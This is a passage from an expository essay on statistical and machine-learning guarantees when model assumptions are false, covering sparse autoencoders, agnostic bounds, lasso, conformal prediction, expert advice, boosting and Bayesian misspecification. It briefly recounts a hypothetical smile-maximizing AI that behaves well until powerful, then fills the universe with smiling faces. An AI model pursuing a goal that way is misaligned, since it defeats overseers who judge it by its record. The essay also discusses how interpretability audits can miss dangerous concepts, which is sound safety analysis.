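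| Accuracy of classifiers built on entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An entry could still learn a good deal under this restriction. For example, an entry made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular concept is within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. When the researchers fixed the entries completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, though classifiers did as well as before in at least one setting. Training the dictionary therefore improves some results, but a high score on these tests isn't enough to show that the entries are right. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests rather than passing judgment on sparse autoencoders.

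### Are the entries useful?

A dictionary could be useful even if it doesn't contain the network's own concepts, and usefulness is easier to test. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained classifiers on a few selected dictionary entries and compared them with five standard methods that used the original activations of Gemma-2-9B.

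The autoencoder computes its entries from the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. They could still help if a few of them matched the concept, because a classifier would then need fewer examples. To test this, the researchers used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with the autoencoder available and once without. The autoencoder won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but having it available slightly lowered the average result on test data. It gave no meaningful improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average in direct comparisons on mislabelled examples and on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts.

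The readable descriptions had some value. One classifier used eight entries to detect the phrase "living room" and did poorly when the texts were in a different language. The researchers asked a language model to rank the entries by relevance, and it put "mentions of living rooms" first and an entry about scientific experiments last. Keeping only the first entry improved the result slightly. The researchers also used entries to find errors in datasets, but simple methods could produce similar results.

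Kantamneni and colleagues list several earlier successes by other researchers, who used dictionary entries to remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a language model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined a single case, and not all of them compared the method with strong alternatives.

Amplifying an entry can also change a model's behaviour in a way that fits the entry's description. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge entry in one of the company's models, and it began to bring up the bridge in its answers. Other attempts at such steering have been disappointing, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is partly because too few entries were active. Amplifying a mixed entry could push the model towards "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish" at once, a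 combination it never encountered in training. If they are right, better settings would help, and better designs might too. Nelson and colleagues built a variant that allows negative strengths. It is more consistent between runs and reconstructs activations more accurately than TopK.

### Are they the network's own?

A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a description because it shows that a direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that the network uses that direction as a unit. Korznikov and colleagues tried to edit a model so that it would place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Their method could change many dictionary entries at once, and 73,728 random directions can be combined to reach any point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. This may be why fixed random entries did as well as they did.

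For steering or classification, it may not matter whether a dictionary's entries match the concepts the network uses, because the user can measure the result directly. It matters much more when a safety auditor searches the dictionary for a dangerous concept and doesn't find it. In the artificial data with rare and common concepts, even the best autoencoder missed 57% of the concepts, mostly the rare ones, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. If the auditor has labelled examples of the concept, a classifier trained on the original activations is a more direct check, because it can work even if the dictionary has no entry for the concept.

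## Which guarantees hold even when the assumption is false?

A learner limited to rules with three features can have a weaker guarantee even if all 20 features matter. Its risk is guaranteed to be close to the lowest that any such rule can achieve, but not necessarily low. Several methods for regression and forecasting also have guarantees that need no assumption about the pattern, though most still need one about the sampling.

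### The best rule in the class

Agnostic learning has the same goal as testable learning, which is to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose risk is within ε of the lowest in the class, whether or not the class contains the true function.

For a finite class, minimizing training error is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the margin for held-out error, the training error of one fixed rule on m independent examples differs from its risk by more than ε/2 with a probability of at most 2e^(−mε²/2). The probability that this happens to at least one of |H| rules is at most |H| times as large. If it happens to none, the best rule in the class has a training error at most ε/2 above its risk. The learner's choice has a training error no higher than that, and a risk at most another ε/2 higher. Requiring that 2|H|e^(−mε²/2) be at most δ gives

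m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

For the 291,840 rules that use three of 20 features, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 14,306 examples, compared with 344 if we assume that some rule in the class is perfect. For ε = 0.01, the numbers are about 358,000 and 1,719.

The number of examples needed grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε because a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule. The learner has to compare rules that all make mistakes, and may have to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 25% by counting mistakes. With m examples, the chance variation in a measured error rate shrinks only like 1/√m, so halving ε takes four times as many examples.

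How much the guarantee is worth depends on the truth. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and the learner has 14,306 examples:

| True pattern | Lowest risk in the class | Guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|
| A three-feature rule, with 10% of labels flipped at random | 10% | 15% |
| "Yes" if most of the first 19 features are present | 35.8% | 40.8% |
| Parity of all 20 features | 50% | 55% |

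In the second row, the learner's assumption is false, but the bound still guarantees a lower risk than a coin toss. However, a rule that just counted the 19 features would make no mistakes. For parity, the guarantee is useless because a coin toss has a risk of 50% without any data.

### The lasso without a linear model

The main theorem about the lasso assumed a linear model, sparsity and a condition on the correlations between variables. Greenshtein and Ritov (2004), in *Persistence in high-dimensional linear predictor selection and the virtue of overparametrization*, showed that the lasso predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule with the same limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, even when none of these assumptions holds and there are no true coefficients to find.

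Wasserman gives a short proof that assumes only i.i.d. cases and bounded variables. For simplicity, let the outcome Y and the p variables all lie between −1 and 1. L is the lasso's upper limit on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients β.

1. The squared error (Y − β₁X₁ − … − βₚXₚ)² is a weighted sum of products of two variables, such as YX₁ or X₁X₂. The risk R(β) uses the expected values of these products, and the training error uses their averages in the data.
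2. The weights are products of two numbers from the list 1, −β₁, …, −βₚ. The absolute values in that list add up to at most L + 1, so the absolute weights add up to at most (L + 1)².
3. Let Δ be the largest gap between the average of a product and its expected value. The training error and the risk then differ by at most (L + 1)²Δ, for every β within the budget at once.
4. Each product lies between −1 and 1, and there are (p + 1)² of them. By Hoeffding's inequality and the same addition of probabilities as before, Δ is at most √(2 ln(2(p + 1)²/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

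The lasso minimizes training error within the budget, so its risk exceeds the lowest possible one by at most twice the gap in step 3:

R(lasso) ≤ R(best β within the budget) + 2(L + 1)² √(2 ln(2(p + 1)²/δ)/n).

Near-duplicate variables do no harm here, because the proof never asks which of them the lasso selects. For 10,000 variables and δ = 0.05, the added term is:

| Budget L | 500 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
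|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 72 | 1.6 |

Since Y lies between −1 and 1, always predicting zero has a risk of at most 1, so the bound is uninformative in three of the four cases. With a million observations and a budget of 1 it can be informative, and even a million variables would raise the added term only to 0.06. The budget matters far more than the number of variables. Greenshtein and Ritov prove that the added risk vanishes if the budget L grows more slowly than the fourth root of n/log n, or more slowly than the square root of n/log n if the data are normally distributed. They advise trying several budgets and comparing the results on a test set.

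The added term shrinks like 1/√n, whereas the bound that assumed a sparse linear model shrank like 1/n. The same slowdown occurs in agnostic learning, and according to Wasserman, no method can avoid it without further assumptions.

The best predictor within the budget may also be poor. In the earlier example with a thousand coefficients of 0.05, the best predictor with a budget of 1 gives each variable a coefficient of 0.001. Its squared error on new cases is 3.40, compared with 3.50 for a constant prediction and 1 for the true coefficients. Even with unlimited data, the lasso with this budget would only get down to 3.40. A budget of 50 would allow the true coefficients but raise the factor (L + 1)² to 2,601.

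### Splitting the sample

Many users also want to say something about the variables that a method selected. The results of Leeb and Pötscher show how hard this is when the same data serve for selection and for estimating the error. Wasserman (2014), in *Discussion of "A significance test for the lasso"*, describes a way around the difficulty that he developed with Ryan Tibshirani:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
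2. Use the first half to select variables, by the lasso or any other method.
3. Use the second half to estimate the prediction error, the increase in that error without each selected variable, and the coefficients of the best linear predictor that uses only the selected variables.

The second half played no part in the selection, so ordinary confidence intervals computed from it are approximately valid whether or not the relationship is linear. For the median error, the intervals can be exact. With 100 held-out errors, the true median lies between the 40th and 61st smallest with probability about 96%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

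Wasserman tried the method on wine data, using the first half to choose a model with five variables, including alcohol, sulphates and pH. On the second half, the 95% interval for the average absolute error was 0.46 to 0.53, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for a model with no variables.

The method avoids the impossibility results by estimating a different quantity, the coefficients of the best linear approximation. These coefficients exist even if no linear model is true, but they may describe only the population at hand. For example, suppose that Y = X². If X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line has a slope of 1, but if X is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the slope is 2.

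The answer also depends on which variables are selected using the first half of the data. In the simulations by Wüthrich and Zhu, the treatment has no effect, but when the lasso misses every control, sample splitting would give a valid interval for the slope of 0.10. Wasserman warns against interpreting such coefficients causally, with the example of a mother who notices that taller children read better and puts her child on a stretching device.

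Some statisticians object that splitting wastes data and that a different random split would give a different answer. Wasserman replies that it is unfair to measure the loss of precision against methods that assume the model is correct. He suggests handling the randomness by making many splits and reporting the union of the intervals, which will be wide if the selection is unstable. One can also avoid splitting by making the intervals wide enough for every model that the method might have selected. When the method selects ten variables out of 10,000, these intervals are about six times as wide as those from splitting, according to Wasserman's formulas and ignoring constants.

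### An interval for the next case

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives an interval for the outcome of a single new case. Suppose we have 99 cases with known outcomes and a new case for which we know only X. For each possible outcome y, we do the following:

1. Add the new case to the data with y as its outcome.
2. Fit a model to all 100 cases, for example by least squares.
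3. Compute the 100 residuals, and discard y if the residual of the new case is among the five largest in absolute value.

The remaining values of y include the true outcome with a probability of at least 95%, even if the model is completely wrong. The proof requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, and that the fitting method ignores their order. Under these conditions, when y is the true outcome, the new case is no more likely than any other to have one of the five largest residuals. Cases are exchangeable if they are i.i.d. or drawn without replacement from a finite list.

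However, a wrong model gives wide intervals. In the example with a thousand small effects, if the errors are roughly normal, a 95% interval based on held-out residuals would extend about 3.66 to either side of the prediction for the lasso, 3.67 for a constant prediction, and 2.56 for ridge regression. All three intervals would have the guaranteed coverage.

The 95% is also an average over all new cases. If nine patients in ten are easy to predict, the intervals could cover all of them but only half of the others, and the average would still be 95%. If new cases differ systematically from old ones, as emeralds might after 2030, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

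*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys methods that adjust their predictions in response to past mistakes and have guarantees for any sequence of outcomes, including an online form of conformal prediction. A simple version predicts an interval for each outcome, widening it by 19 small steps after each miss and narrowing it by one step after each hit. If the width stays within fixed limits, the widening and narrowing must balance in the long run, so about one interval in 20 misses. But a forecaster could achieve this by reporting "any number" 19 times and an empty interval the 20th time, so the long-run frequency alone doesn't make the intervals useful.

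### Advice from experts

Forecasting a sequence from expert advice requires no assumption about the data. In each of n rounds, N experts each predict a number between 0 and 1. An expert can be a person, a statistical model or a fixed rule. The learner sees the experts' predictions, makes its own, and then learns the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The loss is the absolute difference between prediction and outcome.

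The learner predicts a weighted average of the experts' predictions. Each expert's weight is proportional to e^(−γS), where S is the expert's total loss so far and γ = √(8 ln N/n) for N experts and n rounds. With 100 experts and 1,000 rounds, γ is about 0.19, so an expert with ten more mistakes than another has about 15% of the other's weight.

The learner's regret is its average loss minus that of the best expert. For every possible sequence, it is at most

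√(ln N/(2n)).

This is about 0.05 for 100 experts and 1,000 rounds. With a billion experts it would be about 0.10.

The proof uses the sum of e^(−γS) over all experts, which starts at N and ends at no less than the best expert's term. By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of the sum changes in each round by at most γ²/8 minus γ times the learner's loss. The learner's total loss can therefore be large only if the sum has become small, which happens only if every expert has done badly. Together, the upper and lower bounds on the final sum show that the regret is at most ln N/(γn) + γ/8, a bound that the chosen γ minimizes.

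If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, even the best of 100 experts will probably have an average loss close to one half, so the guarantee only limits the learner's average loss to about 0.55 or slightly less. Always predicting one half would do at least as well.

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), Jacob Steinhardt uses this theorem to dispute the common claim that frequentist methods need a correct model or i.i.d. data. He calls a method "frequentist" if it doesn't start from a prior distribution and update it, as Bayesian methods do. His example is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but can hear other people's bets before each race. After a moderate number of races, the bettor will have done almost as well as the best of the others, no matter how the race results depend on one another. Assuming at least one predictor in the class is good, the learner is guaranteed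 to do nearly as well. Steinhardt extends this to a class that contains every computer program, with a penalty for long ones.

In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, doubted that such guarantees help when circumstances change. He described an AI that maximizes smiles. At first it makes people happy, so no one could tell from its good record that it would fill the universe with tiny smiling faces once it was powerful enough.

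The theorem supports his doubt, because it limits only how far the average loss over all rounds can exceed the best expert's, and it assumes that the loss in any round is at most 1. With 100 experts and 1,000 rounds, it allows a total loss up to 48 above the best expert's. A bettor with small stakes can accept that, but the theorem offers no protection when one mistake may be irreversible.

Steinhardt replied with a sketch in which the learner can also query its programmers for a small fixed penalty, and would do so as long as it was noticeably uncertain. He conceded that we could not reason about such a case without any assumptions, because of a version of the grue problem in which a slightly longer program attaches an enormous penalty to the present decision. He added that a Bayesian doesn't solve this problem either, but only gives such programs a low prior probability.

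Chris Stucchio (2014), in *Adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, argues that protection against an opponent who chooses the outcomes belongs to game theory rather than frequentist statistics. That objection is only about labeling, but he also argues that such an opponent is a poor model of most situations. For example, people stop clicking on an advertisement because fashions change, not because they want to harm the advertiser. A method that prepares for the worst sequence of outcomes may therefore miss regularities that a suitable statistical model would use.

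### When a little noise ruins a method

Some popular methods can fail badly as soon as their assumptions are slightly false. One is boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules. Many versions, including AdaBoost, choose the weights by minimizing a convex penalty, which is high when the vote disagrees with an example's label and falls towards zero as the vote agrees more strongly. This penalty is used in place of the number of mistakes, which is much harder to minimize.

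Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, used four examples, all with the correct label "yes". Each has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier answers "yes" if α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ is positive. Any positive α₁ with α₂ = 0 classifies all four correctly. Now suppose that each label is flipped with a probability of 10%. For the logistic penalty, ln(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the vote in favour of the observed label, the best weights are about α₁ = 2.3 and α₂ = 18.8:

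| x₁ | x₂ | Copies | Vote for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.32 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 2 | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.96 |

The classifier gets two of the four wrong, no better than tossing a coin. With 10% noise, the expected penalty for a single example is lowest when its vote is about 2.2. To reach that on the small examples with x₁ alone, α₁ would have to be about 220, and a flipped label on the first example would then carry a penalty of about 220. The learner therefore keeps α₁ low and relies on x₂. The last example pulls α₂ up five times as strongly as each of the two middle ones pulls it down, so it outweighs their combined pull.

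Long and Servedio prove that, at every noise rate between zero and one half, every convex penalty of this kind fails on some such set of examples. Stopping the algorithm early doesn't prevent this, and neither does limiting the sum of the absolute weights. With that limit, the error can still be arbitrarily close to one half.

The agnostic guarantee still holds here, because the learner found the vote in its class with the lowest penalty. But the user cares about mistakes, and another vote in the same class would have made far fewer.

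Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, reply that the problem is the class of weighted votes rather than convex penalties or boosting. If the learner could choose each example's vote separately, minimizing the logistic penalty would give a vote of 2.2 on every example, which expresses the correct 90% confidence in "yes". No pair of weights produces these votes. A vote of 2.2 on the first example requires α₁ to be 2.2, and the middle examples then require α₂ to be about −218, which gives the last example a vote of about −11. The class contains the right yes/no rule but not the right probabilities, so it is misspecified for this penalty.

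The preprint *What killed the Convex Booster* (2022) presents a boosting algorithm with a convex penalty that can build weighted votes and also other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm finds the correct probabilities at any noise level when it builds these other kinds, but fails when it builds weighted votes. The paper warns against blaming the kind of classifier alone, and argues that the deeper cause is the practice of restricting losses, algorithms and models to convenient forms.

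The two sides agree on the mathematics. Long and Servedio had already noted that the failure depends on the linear form of the vote, and that known boosting algorithms of another type tolerate the noise. Mansour and colleagues complain mainly that later papers dropped this qualification. In their setting, the training data include every possible input, so a richer class does not require more examples, although it would with ordinary data.

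### Are weaker assumptions better?

The economist Aris Spanos disagrees with Wasserman's view that methods with weak assumptions are generally preferable. In *U-PHIL*, part of a 2012 debate on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, he argues that weaker assumptions give less precise results and can be harder to test. For example, we can check whether data look normally distributed, but not whether an unknown density has smooth derivatives up to the third order. He also points out that many supposedly assumption-free methods require i.i.d. data, which he says economists never have.

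The guarantee for prediction with expert advice doesn't require i.i.d. data, but Spanos considers it too crude. For 10 experts and 20 rounds, the regret bound is 0.24, compared with a loss of 0.5 for always predicting one half. He was willing to bet that a statistical model fitted to the regularities in the data would predict better than any expert-advice system.

In his *U-PHIL* reply, Wasserman says that "accuracy is an illusion if it comes from assumptions, not from data". If Spanos has a good model, he can add it to the experts, and an eleventh expert raises the bound only from 0.240 to 0.245. But over 20 rounds the combined forecast may still lose almost five points more than the model would on its own. Wasserman's answer is much stronger for 2,000 rounds, where the bound is 0.024.

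Spanos accepted the remark about accuracy but replied that assumptions are harmless once we have tested them thoroughly against the data. This holds for assumptions such as normality, at least when tests would detect a violation large enough to matter, but not for fragile assumptions such as exact sparsity.

The statistician Christian Hennig raised a different objection in Hennig and Gelman's contribution to *U-PHIL*. A theorem that holds for all data doesn't show that a method will be useful on the data we have. If none of the experts can predict a sequence, the theorem guarantees only that the learner won't do much worse than they do. A method with strong assumptions is at least guaranteed to work where those assumptions hold. He also gave an example in which the apparently safer method is worse. Students at his university rate courses on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Nearly every course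 has a median of 0 or 1, so the median can't rank them, but the mean can, even though the ratings are far from the normal distribution for which it is the optimal estimator.

Wasserman agreed that assumptions also include how we will use and interpret the results, and that sparsity is often assumed for convenience. He still preferred weaker assumptions about distributions when everything else is equal, but it rarely is, because weakening them usually means accepting wider intervals or answering an easier question.

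Andrew Gelman wrote that he uses assumptions all the time and couldn't see how Wasserman's approach would estimate public opinion by demographic group, income and state. He allowed that his own models might not suit Wasserman's problems. Many combinations of demographic group, income and state contain only a few respondents. If five out of ten respondents in a group say yes, the usual exact 95% interval for the group's share runs from 19% to 81%. To get a more useful estimate without interviewing more people, we have to assume that similar groups hold similar opinions.

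## Does a Bayesian learner avoid the problem?

Gelman builds a Bayesian model on the assumption that similar groups hold similar opinions. A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. It then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior distribution.

A Bayesian learner can never raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior probability is zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. If the prior covers only rules that use at most three of 20 features, no amount of data will raise the probability of a rule that uses all 20. Spreading probability over many hypotheses still seems safer than relying on one narrow class, and the posterior also shows how sure the learner is.

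A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 implies that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian learner's posterior concentrates on the truth with probability 1 as the data grow. But that probability is calculated from the learner's own prior, so the theorem does not guarantee success when the prior excludes the truth. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that such a learner still gives probability zero to the data on which it will fail.

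### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose someone allows only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or that it lands heads 80% of the time, and gives each a prior probability of one half. The coin is in fact fair, and 100 tosses give 50 heads. The likelihood is 0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰ = 0.21⁵⁰ under the 30% hypothesis and 0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2⁵⁰ = 0.16⁵⁰ under the 80% hypothesis. The posterior odds are therefore (0.21/0.16)⁵⁰, or about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 30%.

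The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) explains this number. If the true source gives outcome x the probability q(x) and a hypothesis gives it p(x), the divergence is

D = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. For the fair coin, it is 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.223 for the 80% hypothesis. After n tosses, the odds in favour of the closer hypothesis are typically around e to the power of n times the difference. Here that is e^(100 × 0.136), which again gives about 800,000.

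Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses allowed by the prior that have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to models with infinitely many unknowns.

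High confidence in a hypothesis therefore doesn't show that it is true. The odds compare the hypotheses only with each other, so 800,000 to 1 means that 30% fits much less badly than 80%. Someone who trusted this posterior would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next toss is tails, and at that price would lose an average of 20 cents per toss.

The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence can also be far from it in other respects. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and the only hypotheses are "always heads" and "heads 60% of the time". The first tail rules out "always heads", so the 60% hypothesis then has a posterior probability of 1, even though 100% is much closer to the true frequency.

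If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle on any of them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 20% or that it is 80%. Each head multiplies the odds for 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, there is about an 85% chance that the odds favor one hypothesis by at least a trillion to one, even though both are equally wrong. If the tosses continue, the favored hypothesis will keep changing forever.

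The same thing happens when the label is the parity of 20 features and the prior covers only three-feature rules with 10% noise. All these rules are equally far from the truth, but the learner multiplies the odds of one rule over another by nine for each extra mistake the other makes. If two rules disagree on half of all inputs, there is about an even chance that their numbers of mistakes on 10,000 examples differ by 50 or more. The learner then favors the rule with fewer mistakes by odds of over 10⁴⁷ to 1.

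### When the best hypothesis loses

Under Berk's theorem, a Bayesian learner at least converges on the nearest available hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen describe a regression problem in which even this seems to fail. In half of the cases, X is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and the outcome Y is pure noise around zero. The other half lie exactly at (0, 0). The learner considers polynomial curves of every degree up to 50. The true curve is the flat line Y = 0, which is the simplest of them and has substantial prior probability. The learner's only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

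With 100 cases, the average curve under the posterior swings up and down, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the true curve and should help. As the data grow, the posterior moves to curves of higher degree. The same learner does very well if the noise has constant variance.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the outcome depends on four of 50 independent variables, and half of the cases again have zero for every variable and for the outcome. Over the first 100 cases, the learner's average squared error is about three times that of the best hypothesis. Its predicted errors are also smaller than its actual errors. The learner eventually recovers, but recovery takes far more data with 100 variables than with 50. In the published version (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017), they infer that the learner would never recover with infinitely many variables, but stress that they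 haven't proved this.

This happens because a Bayesian learner forecasts by averaging the forecasts of all its hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. A theorem of the statistician Andrew Barron shows that this average does nearly as well as the best single hypothesis, even if every hypothesis is false. This is similar to the regret bound for expert advice. The theorem measures a forecast by its log penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome.

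In this problem, a single hypothesis with a low log penalty also has a low squared error, but an average of many hypotheses with a low log penalty may not. The hypotheses give nearly the same prediction when all the variables are zero, and different predictions elsewhere. Their average is therefore narrow where the variables are all zero and wide elsewhere, much like the true noise. No single hypothesis can match this pattern, because each one assumes constant noise. With more variables, the predictions can differ more, which favours the complex models.

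Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose the noise has variance 1 away from the easy points:

| | Best single hypothesis | Average of complex hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast variance at the easy points | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Forecast variance elsewhere | 0.5 | 3 |
| Squared error elsewhere | 1 | 3 |
| Average log penalty | 1.07 | 0.87 |

The posterior odds between two models depend on the probability each assigned to the outcomes as they arrived. A difference of 0.20 per case in log penalty multiplies the odds by more than 700 million after 100 cases. The odds therefore strongly favor the complex model, although its squared error is three times as large. Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression, because a forecast with a lower log penalty can also be used to compress the data into fewer bits.

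They fix this by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, which they call the learning rate. With η = 1 the learner is an ordinary Bayesian, and with η = 0 it learns nothing. With η = 0.5, 100 cases count as 50, so the odds in the first coin example fall from 800,000 to about 900.

The SafeBayes method chooses η by trying several values. For each value, it goes through the data in order and scores each case using the posterior from the earlier cases. The score is the average log penalty of the individual hypotheses, rather than the log penalty of their average forecast, and the method picks the η with the lowest total. Hypotheses that forecast well only when averaged together therefore don't lower the total.

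In the polynomial example, SafeBayes gave an η of about 0.4 and a good fit. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many cases as it did with a correct model, which is reasonable when half of the cases contain almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was usually only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing η didn't work, because they reward the same group forecasts.

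Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their example is "evilly chosen", but the effect persists on a smaller scale when the easy points have some noise. They also cite a later study in which SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary Bayes on several real data sets. Non-Bayesian methods can also fail, and cross-validation had severe problems when they used it to choose the number of variables. They say in their supplementary material that a lower learning rate doesn't solve every problem of this kind. In the coin example, the learner still favours a wrong answer by 900 to 1.

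### When the prior includes the truth

*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) showed that a Bayesian learner can fail even when its model contains the truth. Its examples concern estimating the centre of a distribution of unknown shape, a problem with infinitely many unknowns. For some true distributions, the estimate stays away from the right value however much data the learner sees. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the prior in such cases assigns exponentially little probability to the hypotheses near the truth. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because the prior assigns probability zero to the set of truths on which the learner fails.

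Small changes to a Bayesian model can also greatly change its conclusions. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, report that for any Bayesian model with finitely many parameters, and any amount of data, some other model within an arbitrarily small total variation distance leads to the opposite conclusion. The result concerns the worst nearby model, so it doesn't imply that a typical small error is so harmful, but it gives Bayesians a reason to worry about fragile assumptions.

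### Checking the model and replacing it

Gelman and Shalizi accept that the posterior cannot reveal that every hypothesis is wrong. In social science, they write, all models are false, and an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. They therefore treat the prior as one more assumption to test, and add a step that is not part of Bayesian updating:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and simulate a new data set of the same size from it.
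2. Repeat this many times.
3. Compare the simulated data with the real data, by eye or by some summary number.

In the first coin example, only about 2 in 100,000 simulated data sets would have 50 or more heads. The user can reject the model on this evidence without having another one. If they then allow every bias from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior, the same 100 tosses give a posterior with 95% of its probability between 0.40 and 0.60.

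Adding "something else" to the original list of hypotheses would have worked less well. The learner can't update the probability of "something else" without knowing how probable the data are under it, and nobody knows that. Gelman and Shalizi add that including such a hypothesis could change the posterior substantially.

They illustrate their approach with a study of income and voting in American states. The first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed income had the same effect in each. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed this was wrong. Once the researchers let the effect vary, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted to include ethnic groups, and the new model also failed, so they extended it again.

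A check finds only the kind of misfit it looks for. A good fit is evidence for the model only if the check would probably have failed had the model been wrong in a way that matters, and statisticians disagree about how often these checks would fail in that case. No check can find an error that leaves no trace in the data, such as a tiny coefficient or a rule that changes in 2030. Revising a model after looking at the data, then computing error margins from the same data, raises the difficulties that Leeb and Pötscher described for variable selection.

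### A prior over every program

Solomonoff induction tries to avoid the problem by leaving out as few hypotheses as possible. In its usual form, the learner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, and its hypotheses are all the computer programs that calculate probabilities for the next bit. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−n). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this essentially solves the problem of induction.

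The error bound follows from the prior weight of the true program. If that program has K bits, the learner's average forecast gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times its true probability. Its total log penalty can therefore exceed that of the true program by at most K ln 2, however long the sequence is. A standard inequality turns this into a bound on the squared differences between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true one. Summed over the whole infinite sequence, their expected total is at most

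(K ln 2)/2.

For a true program of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347, so the expected squared difference averages less than 0.0004 over a million predictions. The bound doesn't require i.i.d. data.

But nobody can run this method, because no algorithm can compute the weighted average over all programs. No computable predictor can have the same guarantee, either. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it at each step and outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor is wrong about every bit. Shalizi's online notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999) recommends a paper by Shane Legg that develops arguments of this type.

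The prior also depends on the programming language. Switching to another language changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator between the two. If the translator has 1,000 bits, the bound can rise by 347. That is negligible over an infinite sequence, but not with only 500 observations. Goodman's puzzle applies here too, because the grue rule can have a shorter program than the green rule in a language where "grue" is a basic word.

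Finally, the bound still depends on an assumption about the world, that some program generates the data or their probabilities. If the assumption fails, a learner can still predict some of the data in certain cases. Suppose every second bit of a sequence is the same and the others follow no computable pattern. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a slightly adjusted version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict the regular bits. The essay describes it as an open question whether this also works when those regular bits are instead random with a fixed probability.

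### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A real learner is also smaller than the world it belongs to, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. Vanessa Kosoy and others developed the theory of infra-Bayesianism for this situation. It applies to learners that act as well as predict, and its hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified.

An example in the essay shows why the usual guarantees are not enough. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always incurs 1 more unit of loss than the other. Its class contains only environments in which the next observation depends on the current action and chance. One policy takes the higher-loss action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the other action. In every environment in the class, the alternation soon breaks by chance, so the policy has low regret.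 But if the observations never stop alternating, the policy incurs the extra loss at every step.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, is a set of probability distributions. For example, a law might specify only that an action leads to a loss with a probability between 10% and 30%. The learner judges a policy by its expected loss in the worst case that the law allows. For every law in the class that the world obeys, the learner's long-run average loss is guaranteed to be at most slightly higher than the best any policy could ensure by relying on that law alone. The true environment doesn't have to be in the class, as long as some useful law about it is.

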